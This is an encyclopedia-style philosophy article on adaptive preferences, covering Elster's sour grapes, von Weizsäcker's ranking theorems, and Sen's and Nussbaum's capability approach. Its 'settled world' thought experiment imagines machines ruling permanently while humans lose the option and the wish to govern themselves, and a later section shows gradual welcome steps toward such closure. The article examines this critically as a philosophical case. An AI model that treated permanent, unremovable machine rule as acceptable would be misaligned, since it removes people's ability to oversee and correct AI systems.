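# Adaptive Preferences: When People Are Content with Options That Have Been Closed to Them

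## What are adaptive preferences?

An adaptive preference is a preference that a person holds because other options are, or seem, out of reach. The usual illustration is Aesop's fable *The Fox and the Grapes*, in which a thirsty fox jumps repeatedly for grapes on a high branch, misses, and walks off saying that they are surely sour. The moral is that people find it easy to despise what they cannot get. The French poet Jean de La Fontaine retold the story in the seventeenth century and ended it more kindly, asking whether the fox had not done better than complain. Jon Elster, the Norwegian social theorist who named adaptive preferences, quoted La Fontaine's lines at the head of his chapter on sour grapes. Most of the later dispute is over whether people who adapt in this way are fooling themselves, like Aesop's fox, or have found a sensible way to bear a loss, as La Fontaine's fox may have.

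### Preferences and options

The definition borrows two terms from economics. A preference is a ranking. A woman prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea above coffee, whether or not the kitchen has either. The feasible set is the options she can choose among. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, calls this pair the traditional apparatus of the economist. On the standard account, a rational person picks whatever she ranks highest within her feasible set, and her ranking does not depend on what the set contains.

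Let *F* be the fox's feasible set, and let *g* ≻ *b* mean that he ranks grapes above berries. While *F* = {*g*, *b*}, he eats grapes. When the grapes move out of reach, *F* shrinks to {*b*} and he eats berries. On the standard account, his ranking is still *g* ≻ *b*, so he eats the berries with regret. In the adaptive case, the shrinking of *F* changes the ranking itself to *b* ≻ *g*, and the regret disappears. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, presents this as a departure from the orthodox view, since the preferences behind a choice "may be shaped by the constraints". The fox eats berries in both cases, so an observer who sees only what he eats cannot tell whether his preferences have adapted.

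The word "because" in the definition rules out the preference of a fox who never cared for grapes. He also ranks berries higher, but the height of the branch did not shape his taste. The word "seem" covers people who are wrong about their options. Robeyns points out in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that a person may have real access to something, believe that she does not, and settle for less than she could have had.

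An option is foreclosed when it has left the feasible set and nobody has a realistic way to restore it. Grapes on a high branch are infeasible for a fox but not foreclosed, because a ladder would bring them within reach. If blight kills the last vine, grapes are foreclosed. Wanting the grapes on the branch may lead the fox to learn to climb, but if it still wants grapes after the blight, it can only be disappointed.

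The fable fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the fox changes a belief. The philosopher Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, notes that the grapes are not sour, so the fox has made a mistake. If he had simply stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, makes the same distinction more sharply, arguing that the fox is irrational because he adopts a belief for reasons that have nothing to do with its truth. In real life the change of belief and the change of taste often come together, but they are open to different criticism, because tasting the grapes would refute the belief and no similar test would refute a new taste for berries.

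### Where the idea came from, and how authors narrow it

Elster introduced the term in a 1982 essay, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, and returned to it in the book a year later. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related worry about the contentment of deprived people in the same decade, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it in a 2000 book and the article *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001). These authors did not all mean the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of what is wrong with the fox's preference. For Elster, the problem is that the fox formed it unreflectively, in response to his belief that he could not have the grapes. Nussbaum objects instead to what the fox prefers, because going without the grapes is a worse option than eating them.

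Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and women's empowerment, defines adaptive preferences as bad for the people who have them. In her definition, which Robeyns quotes, the preference is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that did not favour her flourishing, and others do not think she would have formed it under better ones. In her handbook chapter *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader defends this focus on well-being rather than autonomy by arguing that observers are especially likely to discount what deprived people say about their own lives if they define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy.

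The definitions give different results for a child who once wished to fly but no longer does. Breakey reports that Nussbaum counts this as an adaptive preference and thinks people are better off for having it. It is also adaptive by the neutral definition, since the child gave up the wish because flying was impossible. By Khader's definition it is not, because a life without flying is consistent with flourishing. The neutral definition has the advantage of leaving open whether contentment with closed options is bad for people, instead of settling the question in advance.

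### Changes that resemble adaptation

Suppose the fox does get a grape, bites it, and finds it sour. He also ends up ranking grapes below berries, but he has learned something about grapes. The test is whether his ranking would have changed if the grapes had stayed within reach. The fox who tasted a sour grape would still have changed his ranking, but the fox who couldn't reach the grapes would not. This test is harder to apply when limited options also keep a person ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. When offered work as a cook or a gardener outside the monastery, he stays because he has no conception of either life. He hasn't learned anything bad about cooking or gardening, and he didn't give up an earlier desire for them. But his preference still depends a good deal on what his upbringing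 kept from him, so it seems reasonable to treat it as adaptive in the broad sense.

People's felt happiness can also recover without any change in their preferences. Psychologists call this recovery hedonic adaptation, the tendency to drift back towards an earlier level of happiness after a good or bad change. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) traces the modern discussion to a 1971 paper by Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill". The clearest evidence that preferences can stay the same despite this recovery is medical. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility in public policy* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a survey of people with a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Respondents were asked to imagine that they had ten years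 to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowel function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, although their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In studies of dialysis patients, many said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. These trades were imaginary, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but patients who no longer preferred a healthy bowel would have had no reason to give up any time.

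Other people stop acting on a desire without losing it. Breakey calls this resignation and describes two routes to it. In learned helplessness, experience teaches a person that nothing she does improves her situation, so she stops trying. In learned worthlessness, humiliation or moral teaching convinces her that her wishes give no one a reason to act. His example is Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum discusses in her chapter *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage before leaving, and seems to have thought the abuse painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. Breakey objects that she hated the abuse and put up with it, but never came to prefer it. On Nussbaum's own description, he appears to be right about the desire, though Vasanti had certainly come to believe she could claim less.

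Resignation is easy to mistake for adaptation because both produce the same behaviour. If the fox has only berries to eat, eating them doesn't show whether it still wants grapes. Khader calls this mistake "psychologizing the structural", and a review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains it as assuming that people's choices reflect their all-things-considered preferences when they may only be making the best of a bad situation.

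Finally, someone may talk a person out of a desire. A friend might persuade the fox that the grapes belong to a poor farmer, or a preacher might convince him that fruit is sinful. Breakey observes that after argument, indoctrination or religious decree, a person may still have the desire but resist it on moral grounds; in other cases the desire goes too. Either way the cause is persuasion, which works just as well on someone whose options are open. Actual cases can involve both persuasion and closed options. If a ruler closes the universities to women and then teaches that study is unwomanly, he has restricted their options and tried to change their opinions, and a woman who no longer wants a degree may not know which changed her mind.

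### Three theories of well-being

Whether an adaptive preference is good or bad for someone depends partly on what makes a life good for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being. The standard classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides theories of well-being into three kinds.

Hedonism holds that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection to it is Robert Nozick's experience machine. This imaginary device would give a person whatever experiences she valued most, such as that of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was connected to it. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a serious mistake, however pleasant the experiences.

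According to desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when what she wants actually happens, so the would-be novelist on Nozick's experience machine does not get what she wants. Some versions are based on what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts, partly to deal with cases like the orphan monk.

Objective-list theory holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Its defenders disagree about what belongs on the list, though achievement and autonomy often appear on it. Critics find the theory elitist because it implies that people can lack an important good without missing it.

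Theories of well-being differ on whether the same adjustment makes a person better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disability applies them to people who become disabled. Under hedonism, getting used to an unpleasant sensation makes them better off because they feel less pain. Under desire-satisfaction theory, exchanging their old goals for ones they can reach makes them better off because more of their desires are satisfied. Under an objective-list theory, neither change is an improvement in itself unless the list includes pleasure or satisfaction, but learning new skills may give them more of what is on the list.

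### The settled world

An imagined society puts the problem in its purest form. Call it the settled world. It has these features:

1. Machines govern. They make and enforce the laws, and no person or assembly can overrule them.
2. Machines do the research and allocate the resources. People may study, invent and trade if they enjoy it, but nothing large depends on the results.
3. People are safe and healthy, and nobody lacks food, housing or company.
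4. People are content. They report high satisfaction with their lives, and their moods from day to day bear the reports out.
5. Private life is free. People choose their own friends, partners, faiths and pastimes.
6. People know the facts. They understand who rules, they can read about the time when humans ruled, and the machines neither deceive them nor campaign for their approval.
7. People cannot take back control or change the order, and their descendants will not be able to either.
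8. Few people wish to do so. In the first generation many did, and the wish faded after the option had gone. Later generations grew up without it.

The settled world is a locked-in world because its social order is permanent, and the people living in it can no longer change its main features. Self-government is a foreclosed option there. The people know their situation, unlike the novelist in Nozick's experience machine, who is wrong about what she has done. The example doesn't specify how the order began, so people may have voted for it, drifted into it, or lost a fight.

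Changing one feature of the case while holding the rest fixed may change our judgement of it. People's acquiescence would look much more like a choice if they could dismiss the machines at the next election and never did, and less like one if the machines lied about the past. A first generation that remembers governing itself may have lost something that its grandchildren never had.

If nearly all of these people reported satisfaction in a survey, that would not settle whether their lives go well, because citizens who had stopped wanting self-government and citizens who still wanted it but had cheered up would give the same answer. A researcher would do better to borrow the question that Loewenstein and Ubel describe and ask how many months of life each citizen would give up for a share in ruling. Anyone who names a figure above zero still wants that share, however cheerful she is. An answer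 of "none" is harder to interpret. The citizen may have watched the machines at work and concluded that they govern better than people did, or she may have stopped caring because caring had become useless. Even if she stopped caring for that reason, it remains to be shown that she is worse off for it.

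## How did Elster explain sour grapes, and why does it trouble utilitarianism?

A citizen of the settled world who stopped caring about self-government because caring had become useless may not know why she stopped. Elster explained how such a change can happen without the person noticing. He also argued that it is a problem for utilitarianism, the theory that the best arrangement is the one that gives people most of what they want. Suppose a farmer fences off the grapes and the fox decides they were sour anyway. A utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences will conclude that the fence does him no harm, but the fence is the reason he has those preferences. Elster first made the argument in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, a collection of papers for and against the theory.

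### A process behind the person's back

On Elster's account, the process starts with discomfort. Wanting many things one cannot have is hard to live with, and the strain eases if those things come to look less attractive. He likens this to the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's name for the way people bring clashing attitudes into line. The fox wants the grapes but learns that he cannot reach them, and the clash is unpleasant until his opinion of the grapes falls. He never decides to want them less. Elster calls this a causal process taking place "behind my back" and compares it to a drive. He took the psychology from Festinger and ran no experiments of his own, so his account does not show how often preferences change in this way.

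People can also adjust their desires on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended, and Elster calls this character planning. Someone who plans her character notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and tries to want what she can get. She acts on a second-order desire, a desire about what to desire. As evidence that a drive is different from this, Elster points to people who want things more because they cannot have them. He calls these preferences counteradaptive and observes that nobody could choose to have them. Some drive must therefore produce them, and another drive plausibly works in the opposite direction.

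Sour grapes and character planning can leave a person equally content, but Elster expects their results to differ. One difference is that sour grapes usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, while planning is meant to raise her opinion of what she has. A man in a mediocre marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may learn to appreciate his wife. Mongin agrees, but points out that this difference is hard to express in ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero. A ranking can show that the man now places his wife above the other women, but not whether he came to think more of her or less of them.

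The other difference is that sour grapes tends to make people give up more than they have to. Someone planning her character can in principle fit her wants exactly to her possibilities, but a drive isn't guided by that aim. A labourer who can't own land might stop wanting it, which is enough to end his frustration, but also come to feel that he shouldn't haggle over wages, although nothing prevents him from doing so. Elster took the point from Paul Veyne, a historian of the ancient world, who thought rulers' subjects became meeker than their situation required.

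Overshooting seems to be a testable prediction, but Mongin complains that Elster never tested it and that mixed cases would make it hard to test. Mongin gives the example of a soldier who asks to go to the front in the hope of becoming braver. The soldier plans to change his character but relies on an unplanned process to change it. If he ends up far too indifferent to danger, his case is evidence neither for nor against Elster.

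### Learning, precommitment and manipulation

Elster distinguishes sour grapes from learning mainly by whether the new preference lasts when the old situation returns. He discusses a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city for higher pay. Sen had written that such reluctance need not last, so a government deciding whether to encourage the move shouldn't give it too much weight. Suppose he moves and comes to prefer the city. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may just have got used to it. Elster's test is to send him back to the farm. If he learned something, he will still prefer the city, but if he only adapted, his old preference for the country will return.

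Elster doesn't claim that the test is perfect. Addictions can be irreversible too, and people sometimes unlearn things. The test also can't be run on a foreclosed option, because nobody can send the labourer back to a farm that no longer exists. But the distinction matters a good deal to a utilitarian. If preferences change through learning, she can count the preferences of people who have tried both lives. If the labourer prefers whichever place he lives in, trying both doesn't tell her which preference to count. Even where experience does inform people, Elster sees a drawback in having too much of it. People who spent alternate years of their childhood in the country and the city would be better informed when choosing between them, but they would have "less substance as persons".

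Elster distinguishes sour grapes, in which restricted options shape preferences, from precommitment, in which people restrict their own options because of what they already prefer. Some couples, for example, marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. He admits that precommitment can lead to sour grapes. A couple may marry because they love each other and later love each other partly because they are married, which is why some people refuse to marry at all.

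The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to make other people want what you want them to want. Elster agrees that contented subjects are convenient for rulers, but he doubts that rulers can usually produce contentment on purpose. He thinks subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, and the benefit to rulers is a side effect. If he is right, the fact that a population has adapted does not show that anyone planned it, and its preferences may be unsound even if no one did.

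Wishful thinking changes what a person believes about her situation rather than what she wants from it. An employee who misses a promotion may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Both relieve the disappointment, but their later effects can differ. Elster cites *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the United States Army, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers may instead stop wanting promotion where it is rare and start wanting it again where it becomes frequent enough. A utilitarian could dismiss frustration that rests on a mistaken belief about one's chances, but would find it harder to dismiss the frustration of soldiers who have begun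 to want more.

### What makes a want autonomous

Elster objects to sour grapes because it undermines autonomy, so he needs a way to tell which wants are autonomous. He starts from the definition of freedom as being able to do what one wants. Isaiah Berlin had objected that, on this definition, a ruler could free his subjects by removing their desires. Elster answers that freedom is being able to do what one *autonomously* wants. He then offers a test that rules out sour grapes, though not other ways a want can fail to be autonomous. If a woman wants to stay in her village, is free to stay, is free to leave, and knows all this, then a lack of alternatives did not produce her wish to stay.

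Unfulfilled desire is a more surprising kind of evidence. A person who wants to do many things she isn't free to do has evidently not adjusted her wants to fit her options, which gives some reason to trust her other wants too. By contrast, Elster is suspicious when the best thing a person can imagine is also the best thing she can get.

This suspicion isn't proof, because a Stoic might be in the same position after years of deliberate effort. To separate the two cases, Elster tentatively proposes a further condition. A person's preferences are autonomous only if she would never strictly prefer *x* to *y* under one feasible set and *y* to *x* under another. She may become indifferent between options she used to rank, or start to rank options she used to be indifferent between. The fox fails this condition if it goes from *g* ≻ *b* to *b* ≻ *g* when the grapes move out of reach, but it would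 pass if it came to like berries exactly as much as grapes.

Elster gives the example of a free civilian who might prefer being free to being a prisoner in a concentration camp, and being a prisoner to being a guard. Once inside the camp, he might come to rank being a guard first, freedom second and being a prisoner last, which moves being a guard from last place to first. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked being a guard below both, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-command.

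None of these tests defines autonomy. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, concedes that he can't give a positive account of it, but says that autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs. In the book he treated it as whatever remains after removing desires that were formed in suspect ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular. Sour grapes is supposed to be bad because it undermines autonomy, but we can only identify autonomy if we already know that sour grapes is bad.

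Colburn also argues that Elster never properly separates sour grapes from character planning. Calling sour grapes "causal" doesn't help, because planning has causes too. Calling it unconscious is too broad, since people rarely choose consciously to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. Defining character planning as the shaping of desires by a second-order desire also fails, because the second-order desire may itself be a case of sour grapes. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife has learned to want to have only obedient desires, so she suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes.

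He begins his repair by defining people as autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. A *covert* influence prevents them from deciding for themselves. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference once she was aware of the influence. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience leaves wanting some, no one in the audience could sincerely give the flashes as her reason. In the same way, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Character planning is not covert, because the planner knows what she is doing.

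This explains what was wrong with the fox, but it seems to work less well for changes of taste that involve no false belief. A dancer whose injury ended her career may know that she lost interest in dancing because she could no longer do it, and still have no interest. Her preference is adaptive in the neutral sense but not covert in Colburn's sense. It is also unclear why covertness should matter so much. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly, and Colburn himself grants that his solution will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or don't value it.

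### The argument against utilitarianism

Ordinal utilitarians use only people's rankings of options, while cardinal utilitarians think satisfaction comes in amounts that they can compare between people and add up. Elster argues against both as follows.

1. Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants.
2. What people want depends partly on what they can get. When an option goes out of reach, they may come to rank it lower without noticing why.
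3. An arrangement that withholds an option can therefore remove the want for it, and with the want goes the frustration that would have counted against the arrangement.
4. If two arrangements each lead people to prefer what they have, an ordinal utilitarian has no ground for choosing between them.
5. A cardinal utilitarian can choose, but she must favour whichever arrangement produces more satisfaction, even if people are satisfied because they have stopped wanting anything better.
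6. In at least some cases that is the wrong choice.
7. So the satisfaction of wants cannot be the only standard for judging arrangements.

Elster thinks a theory of justice should guide action and should not badly offend our considered judgements about particular cases. In his argument, ordinal utilitarianism fails to guide action (step 4), while cardinal utilitarianism gives guidance that offends our judgement (steps 5 and 6). Richard Holton separates these two failures in his preface to Elster's book. If people adapted without limit, he writes, any policy would satisfy them, so aiming to satisfy them could not help anyone choose a policy. The further complaint is that satisfying an adapted want just doesn't seem good enough.

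The argument depends most on step 6, which Elster defends with the example of the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He compares pre-industrial society (*x*), the industrial society that replaced it (*y*), and a fairer industrial society in which more people share the benefits (*z*). Before industrialisation, people rank *x* first. Afterwards, they rank *z* above *y* and *y* above *x*. They have more than their grandparents had, but their wants have grown faster than their incomes, and they are frustrated because they can now imagine *z* but don't live in it. Elster stipulates that the industrial population's total satisfaction in *y* is lower than the pre-industrial population's in *x*.

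The ordinal utilitarian cannot choose between *x* and *y*, because *x* is better by the old preferences and *y* by the new ones. The cardinal utilitarian must say that industrialisation was a mistake. Elster finds this unacceptable, because it would mean that the smallest loss of satisfaction always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He would not want society to solve its problems by handing out tranquillisers, and he thinks it no better if people tranquillise themselves by adapting. He claims that even too much frustration can be worth having if autonomy requires it. This goes further than saying that a little frustration adds spice to life, which a utilitarian could accept by aiming for the ideal amount.

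In this example, Elster assumes without showing that the frustration came from new wants rather than mistaken expectations. His tests of autonomy also give conflicting results. The industrial workers' favourite society is one they can't have, which Elster takes as a sign that they are free of sour grapes. But they have also gone from preferring *x* to preferring *y*, and Mongin points out that Elster's other condition forbids this kind of reversal. Mongin also worries about comparing earlier and later rankings, because the condition requires a peasant in 1750 to have had an opinion about factory towns, and it is doubtful that he had one.

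It's also not clear that autonomy is what moves us here. Elster quotes Friedrich Engels, who thought that the old rural life was cosy but "not worthy of human beings". Someone could accept this verdict on the life itself without asking how the peasants came to be content, which would bring her close to an objective-list theory. A determined utilitarian may still insist that if people really were happier in *x*, we should regret leaving it. Elster has no decisive reply to the utilitarian, but he shows that she has to accept this consequence openly and can't escape it by appealing to what people came to want afterwards.

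### Two worlds, scored

A made-up example shows how much depends on whose satisfaction one counts. Equal numbers of people live in an open world, where people govern themselves, and a closed world, where they can't, and all have had time to adapt. Everyone scores both worlds from 0 to 10 by how satisfied they would be there.

| | Score for the open world | Score for the closed world |
|---|---|---|
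| People of the open world | 7 | 2 |
| People of the closed world | 5 | 8 |

Each group prefers its own world. Suppose the people of the open world are deciding whether to close it. They should keep it open, by 7 to 2, if they go by their present preferences, but close it, by 8 to 5, if they go by the preferences they will have afterwards.

The same rules give the opposite answers if the people of the closed world are deciding whether to open it. They now prefer to keep it closed, but once it is open they will prefer it open. Counting earlier preferences therefore favours whatever exists, while counting later ones favours any change, including one that reverses the last, so we can't use either rule to judge which world is better.

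Adding up satisfaction looks more promising, but there are two ways to do it. If we count how satisfied people are in the world they live in, the closed world wins by 8 to 7. If we pool everybody's opinions of both worlds, the open world wins by 12 (7 + 5) to 10 (2 + 8). A typical cardinal utilitarian would use the first method, because she cares about the satisfaction people get rather than their opinion of lives they are not leading.

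She would also have to include the unhappy years of adjustment. Say the open world closes and its people spend ten years at a score of 2 before they reach 8. Compared with life in the open world, each of them (or whoever has taken their place) loses 5 points a year for ten years, or 50 points in total, and then gains 1 point a year. After another 50 years they have made up the loss, and from then on the closed world is ahead. So if the closure is permanent and the adaptation complete, even a small gain in satisfaction will eventually outweigh any amount of misery in the first generation.

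This comparison assumes that an 8 in the closed world means more satisfaction than a 7 in the open one. If people in the closed world have lowered their standards, so that they say 8 where others would say 6, then people in the open world are more satisfied. But Elster's objection doesn't depend on this difference in scoring. Even if the 8 is accurate, he would deny that it settles which world is better when people in the closed world are satisfied only because they have stopped wanting what the closure took away.

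### Von Weizsäcker's ranking

Economists have their own reason to worry about step 4, because they evaluate policies by people's preferences and usually assume that those preferences are fixed. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length changes with the table's. He argues that the rod may still be useful if we know how it changes, and proves that preferences still yield a consistent ranking when they change in one particular way.

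He calls preferences adaptive when they favour what people already have. The idea is broader than sour grapes, since it covers a commuter who grows fond of her usual route even though every other route stays open. Let *x* and *y* be two baskets of goods, and let ρ(*x*) be the tastes a person settles into after living with *x* for a long time. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers *y* to *x* with tastes ρ(*x*), she also prefers *y* to *x* with tastes ρ(*y*), and the same holds for finding *y* at least as good. For example, if a Berliner with adaptive preferences would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris after living there for a long time. Fixed preferences also count as adaptive, but those of someone who longs for Paris in Berlin and for Berlin in Paris do not.

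The person who always wants to be elsewhere could move back and forth forever and consider each move an improvement. Von Weizsäcker asks when such a circle is impossible. He defines an improvement sequence as a series of baskets in which a person prefers each new basket to the previous one, judging by the tastes she formed while she had the previous one. If such a sequence can lead back to its starting point, "improvement" doesn't rank the baskets consistently.

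Adaptive preferences alone do not rule this out. Here is his counterexample, with three ways of life in place of his letters.

| Where the person formed her tastes | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| On a farm | city, farm, sea |
| In the city | sea, city, farm |
| At sea | farm, sea, city |

A woman living on a farm prefers the city, so she moves, and she is still glad of the move once she has settled in. In the city she starts to prefer the sea, and at sea she starts to prefer the farm. Her preferences are adaptive because every move looks like an improvement both before and after she makes it, yet she ends up back on the farm.

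Von Weizsäcker adds three conditions to exclude such cases. They apply to baskets of divisible goods, so any two baskets can be mixed to form others between them.

- Continuity. If a person prefers one basket to another, a small enough change in either basket, or in her tastes, does not overturn the preference.
- Non-satiation. Whatever her tastes, she prefers a basket that has more of every good she was already getting.
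- Regularity. An indifference curve joins all the baskets that a person rates as equally good. With two goods, take the curves that pass through the same basket under two different sets of tastes. Either they are the same curve or they meet only at that basket. With more than two goods he also needs an assumption about detours: if a person can improve from *x* to *z* by way of *y*, she can also do it by way of some mixture of *x* and *z*.

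His first theorem states that under these conditions adaptive preferences never allow an improvement sequence to run in a circle. The general proof is long, but there is a short one for a special case. Let *U*(*x*; *t*) be the amount of satisfaction that a person with tastes *t* gets from *x*, and assume that people enjoy a basket most when they are used to it. If she moves from *x* to *y* because she prefers *y*, then

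*U*(*x*; ρ(*x*)) < *U*(*y*; ρ(*x*)) ≤ *U*(*y*; ρ(*y*)).

Moving to *y* makes her more satisfied, and getting used to it makes her more satisfied still, or at least no less. The same happens at the next step. Since her settled satisfaction rises with each move, she can never return to where she started.

The second theorem goes in the other direction. Suppose that improvement sequences never run in a circle, and that a person facing the same budget for long enough ends up buying the same things whatever her initial tastes. Then her preferences are adaptive, and a single fixed scale, *V*, ranks *y* above *x* exactly when an improvement sequence leads from *x* to *y*. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, combines the two results to show that improvement sequences are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

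This is a real answer to the ordinal utilitarian's difficulty, and it needs no way of adding up satisfaction. In the two-world example, neither group would agree to switch in one jump. But suppose a half-closed world lies in between. The people of the open world score it 7.5, a little above their own 7, because it spares them some tedious committee work. Once they are used to it they score it 7.6 and the closed world 7.8, and after the final step they settle at 8. They have welcomed every stage, although at the outset they would have given the result a 2. If they would not welcome any step back, the closed world ranks higher. (A political order isn't a divisible basket of goods, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it, but the reasoning is the same.)

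Without the half-closed world, there is no welcome route between the two worlds in either direction, and they remain unranked. Von Weizsäcker's second theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that where people end up doesn't depend on where they start. In a separate discussion, he says that when the starting point does matter, he thinks people are likely to get stuck with an option better than any near it but not the best available.

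A higher place on the scale does not necessarily mean a better life. Suppose someone enjoys her first cigarette, then prefers two a day to one, then ten to two. She welcomes each increase and, once she is used to it, would not go back. Her preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, and heavy smoking ranks above not smoking. To treat the scale as a measure of improvement, he relies on a separate assumption, the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way, as long as they expect not to end up back where they started. That may well be true of rising incomes, the case he has in mind. It is less obvious for the people of the open world, who might refuse the half-closed world if they could see where it led.

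The scale also counts a welcome route that exists even if no one took it. If a conqueror closes the open world overnight, against the wishes of everyone in it, its people still rank higher on the scale than they did before. Von Weizsäcker is fairly relaxed about changes of this kind. He praises entrepreneurs who carry out projects that most citizens would have rejected beforehand but approve of afterwards, once their preferences have changed. Elster distrusts this kind of approval. It may be deserved, if people have learned that the new product is good, but they might also have got used to something they can no longer avoid.

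In the 2014 article, von Weizsäcker goes further and argues that institutions depend on adaptive preferences for their stability and legitimacy. He is probably right about stability, since people who come to prefer the rules they live under have little reason to overturn them. Legitimacy is harder to establish this way, because the subjects of a cruel king may also come to prefer his rule. On Elster's account, they could do so merely because they can't imagine being rid of him.

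## Why do Sen and Nussbaum distrust the contentment of deprived people?

Elster would distrust subjects' approval of a cruel king because of how they came to approve of him. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum start from what the subjects lack. Subjects who are hungry, ill and afraid are badly off even if they have stopped minding. A government that measures their welfare by asking how satisfied they are will underestimate what they need. Sen's alternative, the capability approach, assesses people's lives by what they can actually do and be. Nussbaum developed her own version of it.

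### Functionings and capabilities

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning. A freedom that exists only on paper doesn't count. If no law keeps a girl out of school but the nearest school is a day's walk away, she lacks the capability to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that an evaluation should take account of both functionings and capabilities. In Sen's standard example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could eat.

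A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings she could have achieved, including the one she did achieve. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving have the same functionings as far as food goes, but only the person fasting could have been well fed. When a hungry woman gets used to hunger, she becomes more satisfied with her functionings, although neither they nor her capability set has changed. An official who measures satisfaction will report an improvement, but one who measures functionings or capabilities will not.

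Sen also objects to using income as the measure, even though it doesn't depend on mood and might seem simpler, because people need different amounts of money to achieve the same functioning. A man who can't walk needs more than the price of a bus ticket to get to work. Income also leaves out much of what people lack. In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her 2000 book, Nussbaum describes women who do a full day's paid work and then all the housework and child care, which leaves them few chances to play or use their imaginations.

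According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen thinks that happiness obviously matters, but that it is not obviously the only thing that matters. He deliberately leaves open which other functionings count and how to weigh them. Critics have complained about this, and it is one reason Nussbaum wrote a version of his approach with a definite list.

### Sen's argument

Sen's case against relying on satisfaction runs roughly as follows.

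1. For someone who can't change her situation, constant dissatisfaction is painful and achieves nothing.
2. People in lasting hardship therefore tend to fit their hopes to what seems possible. In a line that Robeyns quotes, Sen writes that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get".
3. Once they have adjusted, they may report that they are satisfied, and may really feel it, although they are as hungry or ill as before.
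4. Measures of happiness or fulfilled desire will then show a small loss where the deprivation is large.
5. A government that relies on these measures will do least for the people who have adjusted most.
6. That is unjust, so the government needs to know about the deprivation itself.

Suppose a government can afford one clinic and must choose between two villages of equal size. The hill village has never had a clinic, while the river village had one until last year. On a scale from 0 to 10, people in the hill village rate their lives at 7 and would rate them at 7.5 with a clinic. People in the river village have fallen to 4 and would return to 7. If the government goes by satisfaction, it should build in the river village, because the gain there is 3 points per person instead of half a point. This would be so even if more people in the hill village are sick and more children die there.

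A utilitarian may reply that these scores leave out too much. Children whose lives the clinic saves will have decades of happiness, and an infected tooth hurts whether or not the person expects to see a dentist. If she counts all this, the utilitarian may well choose the hill village too. But the reply works better for illnesses that hurt or kill than for deprivations that people barely feel. If a woman's mood is unaffected by never having learned to read, a utilitarian who counts only moods must either accept that the woman has lost nothing or start counting something else.

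Step 2 is a claim about how people behave, and surveys only partly support it. But Sen's argument doesn't require everyone to adjust. If some deprived groups adjust and others don't, that is enough to make comparisons of their satisfaction misleading.

### Habit and survival

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before it gave them up, but in Sen's typical cases the person may never have had the desire. A girl who grows up in a house where the men eat first may never wish for an equal share, so she has no frustration to relieve and no earlier preference to reverse. People in the river village are like the fox, since they remember the clinic and might one day stop wanting it. People in the hill village grew up without a clinic and, like the girl, may never have wanted one.

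This makes Elster's tests hard to apply. He would send the labourer back to the farm to see whether his old preference returned, but the girl has no old preference. A researcher could ask what she would have wanted if she had grown up in a fairer house, but the answer would be a guess about someone with a different childhood and probably many other different tastes.

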